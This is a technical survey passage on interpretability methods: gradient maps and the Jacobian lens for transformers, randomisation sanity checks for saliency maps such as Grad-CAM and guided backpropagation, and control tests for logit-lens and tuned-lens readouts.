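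The signs can also differ. An attention layer multiplies each state by a learned matrix before passing it on. If that matrix reversed the sign of the first component, patch A would lower the "dog" logit by 1, while its lens readout would still be 4.

### Taking the gradient one layer earlier

The usual remedy for the blank map is to compute it at the tokens that enter the last attention layer, as in the table. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, do this with a score for each patch i and class c:

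S(i, c) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ∂f_c / ∂Tᵢⱼ

In this formula, Tᵢⱼ is component j of the patch token after the layer normalisation that precedes attention, and f_c is the class logit. Brocki and Chung relate the method to Grad-CAM because both stop the gradient at high-level features. The method is closer to HiResCAM, but it has no ReLU, so the map also shows evidence against the class.

Brocki and Chung note that normalised tokens gave "far better results" than unnormalised ones but do not explain why. The reason is probably the same property that makes gradient times activation vanish before the final normalisation. In the last layer, a patch's state reaches the class token only after layer normalisation, which also gives the same result if the state is doubled. With unnormalised tokens, every patch's score is therefore zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

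The scores are closely tied to attention. In Brocki and Chung's vision transformer, patches that received no attention from the class token always had a score of zero. Brocki and Chung say they have no theoretical argument for this, but one follows from the softmax that produces the attention weights. When patch i's state changes, it affects the class token in two ways: the class token receives a different vector from the patch, and the attention weights shift. Both effects contain the patch's own attention weight as a factor, so both vanish when that weight is zero.

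At the other patches, however, the shift in attention may not be negligible. Brocki and Chung drop it to reach a simpler interpretation, in which the patch's score is the attention weight times the slope of the class score along the vector that the patch passes on. If one also ignores the processing after attention, this becomes a lens readout of the passed-on vector, multiplied by the attention weight. A plain lens readout at the same patch omits both the attention weight and the learned matrix that turns the patch's state into the vector it passes on.

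To test the maps, Brocki and Chung added a linear classifier to a vision transformer trained without labels. The resulting model classified 77.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly. On 1,000 photographs, they removed one patch token at a time before the first layer and recorded the change in the class score. These changes correlated at 0.44 with Brocki and Chung's gradient scores, 0.34 with relevance propagation (an earlier method that combines attention and gradients across layers) and 0.10 with the attention weights alone.

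A correlation of 0.44 is moderate, but even an exact account of the last attention layer would probably not reach 1. By that layer, each token already contains information from other patches, whereas removing a token at the start takes its patch out of every layer. Brocki and Chung also do not treat the removal scores as ground truth, because removing several tokens together could give different results. The repaired gradient map therefore shows which late tokens the class token drew on. It does not show which parts of the photograph supplied those tokens' content, which is what people usually want to learn from a heatmap.

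### The Jacobian lens

The AI company Anthropic released the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define one matrix for each layer l to take the place of the identity:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The readout is then softmax( U norm( J(l) h(l, t) ) ). The matrices J(l) come from 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. Calculating them takes a lot of compute, but then each readout needs one extra matrix multiplication, and each layer's matrix works for every input.

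They average because the Jacobian of a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word when a state contains the corresponding concept and how the model uses that concept in that particular prompt. Suppose a question requires the model to represent Mars in order to answer "red". The Jacobian for that prompt may connect the Mars component of the state to "red", because the computation leads there. Across many unrelated prompts, the same component should mostly make the model more likely to output "Mars".

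Gurnee and colleagues show a case of this kind in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Through successive layers, the Jacobian lens returns "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returns "Mars" and "red", but below about 58% of the network's depth it returns meaningless fragments. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, the Jacobian lens recovered the word more reliably than the logit lens, by a modest margin on two sets and a substantial one on four. It outperformed the logit lens even when the Jacobian was averaged over as few as ten prompts.

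The similarity between the two lenses depends strongly on depth. Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the lenses assign to the same word, using the cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first third of the network, the directions were nearly perpendicular and neither lens gave meaningful readouts. The cosine rose to about 0.7 over roughly the next fifth of the layers, but the lenses' top words still seldom matched. In the last few layers, both the directions and the top words converged. Treating the later layers as doing nothing is therefore a poor approximation near the beginning of this network but a fair one near the end. This fits the difference between the two lenses on Lee and colleagues' photograph of a dog on grass.

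The Jacobian lens also changes the second substitution, about position. Since t′ runs over all later positions, the average includes effects that pass between tokens through attention, which the logit lens excludes. But the average gives no special weight to the position where the model produces its answer. If an image patch in a VLM reads out as "dog", the state there would tend to make the model output "dog" at that position or somewhere after it. This differs from the patch's effect on the answer to a particular question about the picture.

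### What averaging costs on a single input

The Jacobian lens uses slopes averaged over prompts, so its score can be zero for a feature that matters for the input at hand, or nonzero for one that doesn't. Suppose a feature has the value 3, and its slope on the "dog" logit is 2 in half of all prompts and −2 in the other half. Gradient times activation is 6 or −6 in any given prompt, but the average slope is 0, so the lens score is 0. If the slopes are 2 and 0 instead, the average is 1 and the lens score is 3 for every prompt, including the half in which the feature has no effect.

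Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which features survive. An average Jacobian, they point out, "has no reason to behave like any of its elements". They show that the size of its response to a direction in the residual stream is the product of three numbers:

response = magnitude × agreement across later positions × agreement across contexts

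The magnitude is how much a small change in that direction affects the final states, on average. The other two numbers lie between 0 and 1 and fall when the effects point in different directions across positions or prompts. A strong effect that varies with context can therefore count for less than a weaker but consistent one.

The test used artificial sequences generated by hidden variables, some of which appeared in the text either unchanged or reversed, depending on the key symbol just before them. When both keys were equally common, a reversing variable's agreement across contexts was exactly zero for the mathematically optimal predictor, and the variable disappeared from the averaged Jacobian even though the predictor used it every time it appeared. Small transformers trained on the same sequences followed the theory less closely. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order,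 but the reversing variable had much higher agreement than the theory predicted, so the transformers apparently handled it in a partly context-independent way.

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of averaging the Jacobian in three language models by replacing the average with the exact Jacobian for each input. The paper compared the resulting readouts with the model's actual output and recorded how highly each method ranked a known intermediate word. In the table, a lower divergence means the predicted word probabilities are closer to the model's own, and a higher cosine means the approximated output's direction is closer to the real one. The ranks are medians, with 1 the best.

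| Model | Jacobian | Divergence from output | Cosine with output | Rank, factual steps | Rank, arithmetic steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Averaged | 10.43 | 0.405 | 5 | 35 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | This input | 6.76 | 0.373 | 45 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Averaged | 7.30 | 0.485 | 15 | 7 |
| OLMo-2 7B | This input | 4.13 | 0.402 | 74 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Averaged | 4.72 | 0.606 | 16 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | This input | 3.33 | 0.520 | 18 | 3 |

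In all three models, the Jacobian for the actual input was closer to the output by divergence, but the averaged Jacobian was closer by cosine. Which one gave better ranks depended on the task. Averaging helped reveal the unspoken step in chains of facts, although barely in Llama, and helped much more consistently on prompts with translations or misspelled words. It hurt in arithmetic, where the Jacobian for the actual input ranked the intermediate result first in two models and third in the other.

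Mackey and colleagues suggest that the exact Jacobian did worse on some tasks because it also depends on the specific context, which adds noise. Treating context as noise is reasonable if the goal is to list the concepts a state contains. But someone who wants to know what the network did with one photograph needs that context, and averaging removes some of it. Gurnee and colleagues likewise found that the Jacobian lens matched the model's next-word predictions less well than the plain logit lens through most of the network. They consider this an advantage because they built the lens to expose intermediate concepts, not to predict the output.

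Some of the cancellation is avoidable. *JLD* (2026), a method for measuring how different two images look, applies a Jacobian-based lens to the vision transformer DINOv2-S. It squares the response of the network's output to each patch token before averaging over images and positions, so that effects of opposite sign cannot cancel, and keeps the 64 directions with the largest average response. Squaring also discards the sign, so this kind of lens can identify directions to which the output is generally sensitive, but not whether a patch in a given photograph counted for or against "dog".

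## Randomisation tests for saliency maps

A classifier stores what it has learned about dogs in its weights. If replacing those weights with random numbers leaves the "dog" heatmap unchanged, the heatmap can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and some popular attribution methods failed them.

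Looking at a heatmap isn't enough to tell whether it explains a network's prediction, because an edge detector can produce a similar picture. An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, without using a neural network or any training. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, it would trace the dog's ears, eyes and outline, which a viewer could easily mistake for an explanation of the label "dog". Adebayo and colleagues placed an edge detector's output next to saliency maps from Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it.

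### How the tests work

In the parameter test, the experimenter computes a trained network's saliency map for an image, replaces some of the weights with random values, computes the map again and measures how similar the two maps are. The cascading version randomises the output layer first and then works down through the network until no trained weights remain. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were.

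The data test compares saliency maps from two networks of the same design, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe may be labelled "coat". Adebayo and colleagues trained the networks with shuffled labels until they had memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. A map that reflects a learned relation between images and labels should differ between the two networks.

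The parameter test covered Inception v3, which Adebayo and colleagues randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The data test used only the smaller networks. Three kinds of measure compared the maps:

- Rank correlation, computed once on the signed values of the maps and once on their absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of the two maps within small windows.
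- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

### What changed and what didn't

The table gives the results of the parameter test. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

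| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The signs change, but the object stays visible | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Fail |

In one of the failures, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray, first using a network trained on a children's bone-age dataset and then the same network with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

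Guided Grad-CAM's failure affects some of the evidence for Grad-CAM, because Selvaraju and colleagues' two studies with online workers used Guided Grad-CAM pictures, not plain heatmaps.

The two-channel network from the discussion of CAM shows why plain Grad-CAM responds to the weights. With "dog" weights of 2 and −1, the heatmap was brightest at the top left and blank at the top right. If randomising the output layer changes the weights to −1 and 2, the top left goes blank and the top right becomes brightest, with a value of 1.

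Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. When Adebayo and colleagues measured changes in the Inception v3 maps with SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least, along with those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The conclusion that Grad-CAM passes must therefore rest on the other comparisons.

The results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the measure. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after the experimenters had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

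In the data test, the plain gradients changed substantially and the Grad-CAM highlights became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation map also changed visibly, but it still assigned positive values to most of the digit, so someone who saw only that map would probably find it convincing, even though the network had learned nothing true about digits.

Random weights can produce a plausible saliency map because the architecture itself favours certain patterns. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. It changes at edges, so the map looks edge-like even without training.

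### Photographs of a single object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a good method can fail these tests if the images are too simple. On an MNIST image, a correct map for a trained network marks the digit, but a correct map for a random network might mark it too, because the image contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then be similar because of the image, not because of a fault in the method.

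Yona and Greenfeld express this as a problem of confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the comparison. They therefore average the comparison over several tasks t on which the image x could occur:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original parameter test is the special case where all the tasks are natural.

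They then built tasks for which a trained network should need different parts of the image than a random network responds to:

- For the first task, they deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one.
- For the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation each highlighted the object that determined the label.
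- For the third, they put two small ImageNet pictures next to each other, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After training to about 77% accuracy, a ResNet-18 had positive saliency only on the relevant picture. The same network before this training, and a random one, had it on both.

Guided backpropagation therefore responds to the weights, at least on these tasks. The evidence is mainly example maps, and the experiments did not include Grad-CAM. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the revised version.

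However, their objection doesn't help someone who has only a photograph of one dog. If the saliency maps for a trained network and a random one both outline the dog, the outline is no evidence that the trained network learned anything about dogs, whether the method or the photograph causes the similarity. A photograph with a dog and a cat would be more informative.

### Maps that contain a copy of the input

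Integrated Gradients multiplies its averaged gradients by pixel values (or by their difference from a blank image), so the picture is a factor in the map. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the parameter test with and without this multiplication. On an Inception network, the maps without it soon looked random, and their SSIM with the originals was about half that of the maps with it. Rank correlation fell to nearly zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised.

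They also tested text, using the language model BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After randomisation, the maps from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed, with a median cosine similarity to the original maps near zero. The input multiplier matters less here because each word enters the network as a long vector of numbers with no visual structure. The method adds up the scores within that vector, and positive and negative scores tend to cancel. A method's result on images therefore may not hold for text.

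Grad-CAM also uses multiplication, but its weights multiply feature maps instead of pixels. During a top-down cascade, those feature maps keep their trained values until the randomisation reaches the layers that produce them, so some similarity between the heatmaps is expected before that point.

### Similarity scores that reward noise or smoothness

The ranking of methods also depends on how one measures similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that SSIM favours noisy maps. Apart from small constants, one factor of the score for each window is

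2σ(A,B) / ( σ²(A) + σ²(B) )

where σ(A,B) is the covariance of the two maps and σ²(A) and σ²(B) are their variances. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is close to zero and so is the score. A method that ignored the network and the photograph and returned fresh noise every time would therefore do almost perfectly on the parameter test.

Plain gradients may score well partly because gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise in some respects. Binder and colleagues began investigating because the parameter randomisation test disagreed with removal tests. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did poorly on the randomisation test, but they clearly outperformed plain gradients at finding patches whose blurring lowered the class score.

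Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing it with its randomised counterpart. The plain-gradient maps then looked much more similar before and after randomisation, while the similarity of the guided-backpropagation maps barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

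Smooth maps have the opposite problem, because their cosine similarity can stay high even when the ranking of their values changes. The maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) rank their values in exactly opposite order, so their rank correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because all the values are positive and nearly equal. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that a vision transformer's built-in attribution map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation. The rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between the top tenths of the patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

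Grad-CAM heatmaps are smooth and have no negative values, which may explain why their SSIM scores were so high in the original experiments. Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures against random masks and got values near zero, but they ran this check with plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which all give grainy maps. The check doesn't show what score two unrelated Grad-CAM heatmaps would get.

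### What survives when only the top is random

Even with a perfect similarity measure, a faithful map would not change completely during a top-down cascade, because the lower layers keep their trained weights. Binder and colleagues give three reasons for this.

If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, the output can't depend on that part, whatever the upper weights are. In the two-channel example, both features were zero at the bottom right, so the map was blank there with both the trained and the random weights. Binder and colleagues saw the same in VGG-16, where the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed irrelevant after they randomised all layers above the twelfth.

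Strong features also tend to stay influential after randomisation. Binder and colleagues proved that if a neuron's weights are random with a mean of zero, and one group of activations feeding it is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. The output may therefore change completely while the same regions of the image still dominate it.

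The third reason applies to networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a ResNet-34, randomising a single convolution near the end left the class logits strongly correlated with their old values. The network's behaviour had not changed much, so a map that stayed nearly the same was correct.

Binder and colleagues accept the original premise that an explanation should depend on the weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but not which of two passing methods is better, because a larger change may only mean that a method is noisier.

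Randomising from the bottom up avoids some of these problems, since it destroys the features first. Hedström and colleagues compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both, accuracy fell to chance (about 0.1%) after a single layer. But the maps from all the methods they tested changed more under bottom-up randomisation, including those from guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the top-down order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

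The result can also depend on whether layers are randomised together or separately. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports an example for a method that explains distances between a network's representations of two inputs. Randomising one layer alone produced a map whose rank correlation with the original was 0.92. When the top-down and bottom-up cascades reached the same layer, the correlations were 0.02 and −0.18. A high correlation after randomising one layer therefore doesn't mean that the map is independent of the network as a whole.

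### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

Hedström and colleagues also propose a test that does without similarity measures. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and computes their entropy, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. The score is the relative change after full randomisation:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

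The reasoning is that a random network has a less orderly output, so a faithful explanation of it should be less orderly too. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), the reverse of the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues also included purely random maps as a control, and in some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below them.

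Such a result needs careful reading, because Grad-CAM's ReLU can lower its score on the entropy test. If random weights make every position's value negative, the ReLU produces a blank map with an entropy of 0, so the score is −1, the lowest possible. But the map has changed from a highlighted dog to nothing, which would be a clear response to the weights under the original test.

There is modest evidence that the newer tests are more reliable. Hedström and colleagues scored all three tests from 0 to 1 on how consistently they reacted to small and large disturbances of images and weights. The highest score across 16 combinations of networks, datasets and groups of methods was 0.740. One group, tested on VGG-16, contained plain gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and one form of relevance propagation. For this group, the original test scored 0.637, the version with averaged maps 0.688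 and the entropy version 0.630. These differences are about as large as the standard deviations.

The study's findings do agree with Binder and colleagues on whether saliency maps depend on the weights at all. The maps from every method tested changed to some degree when the weights were random, so all the methods pass that basic test, including guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail in 2018.

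### Object detectors and vision transformers

An object detector draws boxes around objects as well as naming them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the parameter test on three detectors with guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each. They scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the random network's map still traced edges or highlighted only the object in question. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both forms of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and both forms of guided backpropagation scored 1.

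Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The scores mostly support this, although they come from only 15 images and the method clearly mattered for Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLUs, so the method discards no negative gradients and reduces to the plain gradient.

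The low scores on Faster R-CNN came from a checkerboard pattern in the guided-backpropagation maps. The pattern shifted when the weights changed but stayed similar enough to keep SSIM high. The verdict is unclear because Padmanabhan and colleagues count every combination as a pass, on the grounds that each map changed in some respect, yet also describe Faster R-CNN as failing. In a data randomisation test on a marine debris detector, no method failed.

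Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, ran the cascading test on HiT, a vision transformer they redesigned so that its patches exchange no information through attention. HiT's class token is a sum of contributions from the patches. Applying the output weights to each contribution gives a map whose values add up to the logit, as with CAM. When they randomised the weights, the new maps' rank and Pearson correlations with the original maps fell below 0.5 and then levelled off.

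Jeanneret and colleagues take this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test doesn't support that conclusion, since it shows only that the maps depend on the weights. The network's design is a better argument, because it guarantees that the map divides up the logit. But this design reduces accuracy. The larger HiT model classified 75.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.1% for a standard transformer of similar size.

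Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied Grad-CAM to two ordinary vision transformers at a normalisation step in the last block. If such a step comes after the last attention operation and the network's output is computed from the class token, the heatmap is blank whether the weights are trained or random, as any gradient map at that depth would be. Grad-CAM would then fail the parameter test, even though neither blank map is wrong.

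### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

If a map is the same for trained and random weights, it can't show what training did to the network. This conclusion applies only to the images and the kind of randomisation tested. The match counts against the method in general only if one can rule out other causes, such as a photograph with a single object, lower layers that kept their trained weights, a blank map or an insensitive similarity measure.

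Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the network's weights in some way. Suppose a faulty program flips every Grad-CAM heatmap from left to right, so that a map that should highlight a dog on the left highlights the lawn on the right instead. The program flips the maps of both the trained and the random network, so the rank correlation between them stays the same. The faulty program would therefore pass the test whenever the correct one does.

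Grad-CAM passed the 2018 randomisation tests, but it still highlighted animals in the part of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' VGG-16 variant could not use.

Cedro and Chlebus found a similar separation across 11 networks and three image datasets. Pretraining made the explanations depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently improve their match with the outlined regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, accordingly treats the two randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, and comparisons between methods need other evidence.

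### Running the test today

Researchers run the parameter randomisation test differently, so a pass in one paper may not mean much in another. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists full, layer-by-layer, top-down and bottom-up randomisation as common variants. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and uses SSIM to compare the maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity after randomising all layers, and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

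Anyone relying on Grad-CAM heatmaps should therefore test the network and layer they plan to use. The safest version randomises every layer, including the learned values in normalisation layers, repeats this with several random seeds, and confirms that accuracy has fallen to chance. The maps from before and after randomisation should be for the same class, and the user should save the values before the ReLU as well as the finished heatmap. The user should also count blank maps separately, because a rank correlation with a constant map is undefined.

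Rank correlation and the overlap of the top regions suit smooth heatmaps better than cosine similarity or SSIM alone. Both need a baseline, because two heatmaps can be similar merely because they are smooth and tend to highlight the centre. Comparing the trained network's heatmaps for unrelated photographs measures this similarity. An edge detector and random noise are useful controls. The edge detector should fail the test, since its output doesn't change when the network's weights are randomised. Random noise will pass despite containing no information about the network, so a pass is weak evidence that a heatmap shows what the network relies on.

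The test images should include some with two objects, only one of which belongs to the class being explained. On these images, the user can also compare the heatmaps for two classes without changing any weights. If the "dog" and "cat" heatmaps are nearly the same, they can't explain why the network chose "dog", even if they change a lot when the weights are randomised. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial image classification, combines such a comparison with Hedström and colleagues' entropy test.

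The data test requires training a second network, so it is practical mainly for small models. If Grad-CAM fails on images with several objects and after full randomisation, the user should not rely on its heatmaps to explain that network. If it passes, the next step is to test it on images where the right region is known and to check whether removing the highlighted parts lowers the logit.

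## Control tests for logit-lens readouts

The parameter randomisation test for saliency maps doesn't work for the words in a logit-lens readout. These words come from the output matrix, so randomising that matrix changes nearly all of them, and even a useless readout would pass.

A control for a lens therefore has to match the claim based on the readout. The claim might be that a patch encodes "dog", that the network's prediction settles on "dog" at layer 9, or that the network relies on what the lens decodes.

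| Control | What a failure would mean | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights | The pattern comes from the architecture, not from training | Run |
| Shuffle or exchange the rows of the output matrix | The "dog" map isn't specific to "dog" | Proposal |
| Subtract what a word scores regardless of the input | The word would have ranked high for almost any input | Run |
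| Compare the readout with the final prediction | The lens doesn't forecast the output, though it may still decode intermediate content | Run |
| Remove the directions that matter to the lens from the model's own states | The lens decodes something that the model doesn't use | Run |

### Random weights and exchanged rows

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, ran the random-weight control on a pattern they had found with the logit lens. In GPT-2 XL, the first-ranked word usually stops changing at an earlier layer than the second-ranked word, the second before the third, and so on. They interpret this as a series of tasks that the model completes one after another. But a GPT-2 XL with random weights showed the same order for the top four words, though less strongly. In both models, a simple classifier could also predict from a layer's state which of these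 tasks the network had reached, with 91.4% accuracy in the trained model (chance was 20%) and 86.1% in the random one (chance was 33%).

Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order in which the top predictions settle is inherent in the architecture. This weakens their interpretation, because a random network has learned no tasks. A simpler explanation may be that, among many random scores, the gap between the highest and the second highest is on average larger than the gap between the second and the third. If each layer changes the scores a little, the top prediction will usually settle at an earlier layer than the second. They found the same order in the class token of a trained vision transformer, so "dog" settling before the runner-up classes isn't good evidence of a learned decision process.

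Other patterns disappear in random networks. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, used lenses to estimate the depth at which most of the change in a network's probability for each word of a text occurs. In ten trained language models, this depth helped predict how long people spend reading the word, even after accounting for how predictable the word is. With the logit lens, it raised the log-likelihood of the reading times by 0.22 thousandths of a nat per word in the trained models and lowered it by 0.03 in four untrained ones. However, without the readout of the input embedding, the improvement in the trained models fell to 0.01. The control shows that the measure depends on training, but it is little evidence that the logit lens tracks anything useful in the middle layers.

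Readable output isn't enough to validate a logit-lens readout either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which split a network's states into many features that are each active on few inputs. Automatic scores for how well a verbal description fits a feature were similar for trained and random transformers, even when the random ones kept their trained embeddings and output matrix. Such partly random networks could also show how often a logit lens returns sensible-looking words by chance. For image classifiers, Vilas and colleagues used randomly initialised vision transformers as a baseline.

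Shuffling the output matrix appears to have been proposed but not yet tried, and the simplest version would show little. Suppose the "dog" row is (1, 0), the "cat" row is (0, 1) and a patch has the state (4, 1). "Dog" scores 4 and "cat" scores 1, and swapping the rows swaps the scores. Any measure that ignores which word is which, such as the highest probability, stays the same. Comparing the "dog" map with maps made from many other rows would be more useful. If the maps for "invoice" and "Tuesday" match the dog's outline equally well, the "dog" map shows only that those patches have distinctive states.

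### The tuned lens and the bias of the logit lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reported the first systematic test of the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability the lens gave each word over a large sample of text, then compared these averages with those from the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages diverged by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The divergence would be 4 bits if, for example, the lens gave each word the model predicts a sixteenth of its probability in the final output, and gave the rest to words the model never predicts. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, diverged from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

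Because of this bias, a word can rank high at a layer for almost any input. Suppose "dog" scores 6 on a patch of lawn and "grass" scores 4, but their average scores at that layer are 5.8 and 1. "Dog" ranks first in the raw readout, but subtracting the averages leaves 0.2 for "dog" and 3 for "grass".

The logit lens gave plausible predictions for GPT-2 but not for BLOOM, GPT-Neo or OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, it often just returns the input word, so a readout of "dog" at the word "dog" is weak evidence.

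Belrose and colleagues propose two causes. The later layers may add something that isn't zero on average, so omitting them removes a constant that the output matrix needs. The layers may also represent the same information differently, partly because a few components of the state have very large values at some layers but not at others. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

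tuned lens(h) = logit lens( A h + b )

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A and b to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions were better in models with up to 20 billion parameters.

Another test used information from outside the lens's own training objective. For questions put to Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues correlated the layer at which the decoded answer stopped changing with the point in training at which the model's final answer stopped changing. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks, and the logit lens did better on the other three. On two of those eight, the logit lens's correlations were −0.10 and −0.34, while the tuned lens's were 0.41 and 0.59. The logit lens can therefore give a misleading picture of which inputs are difficult for a network.

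### Image patches that decode to punctuation

Vision-language models can have a similar bias at their image patches. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, applied the logit lens to patch tokens at layers 26 to 28 and mostly got punctuation marks, articles and prepositions. They then looked for the directions along which the embeddings of caption text vary most, called principal components, and removed the top ones from the patch states:

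v′ = v − Σᵢ [ (v − m) · kᵢ ] kᵢ

Here v is the patch's state, m is the average text embedding, and each kᵢ is one of the removed directions. The formula sets the state's value along each kᵢ to the text average rather than to zero, so all patches end up with the same value there. After this change, patches that had decoded to "a", "in" and "by" decoded to "doorway", "man" and "refrigerator".

A map of where "refrigerator" ranks first would have been blank at that last patch, even though the word could be recovered from the patch's state. Such a map could therefore seem to disagree with a heatmap about the refrigerator only because the lens had decoded a component common to many patches.

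The evidence from the lens is thin, because it covers only eleven patches from four photographs, without a count over a larger set or a comparison with removing other directions. Linear classifiers provide stronger support, as they recognised 80 kinds of object more accurately from the changed states throughout the network. Removing the shared component also reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object from 52.8% to 45.6%. The component hid the object words from the lens, but the model's output also depended on it, so it is not just an artefact of decoding.

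### Does a learned readout belong to the model?

The correction that a tuned lens learns can add inferences the network has not yet made. Suppose a patch's state encodes wheels but not yet a car. If the network usually goes on to output "car" in such cases, the tuned lens can learn to turn wheels into "car". The readout then predicts the output well, but it shows "car" at a layer where the network has not yet computed it.

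Belrose and colleagues limit this risk by training the map on the model's own output instead of on correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for finding information that the model never uses. The map can still improve its score by anticipating the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to skip intermediate steps. For the question that leads from Mars to "red", it returned "red" from about 38% of the network's depth onward. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the vector b, which is the same for every input.

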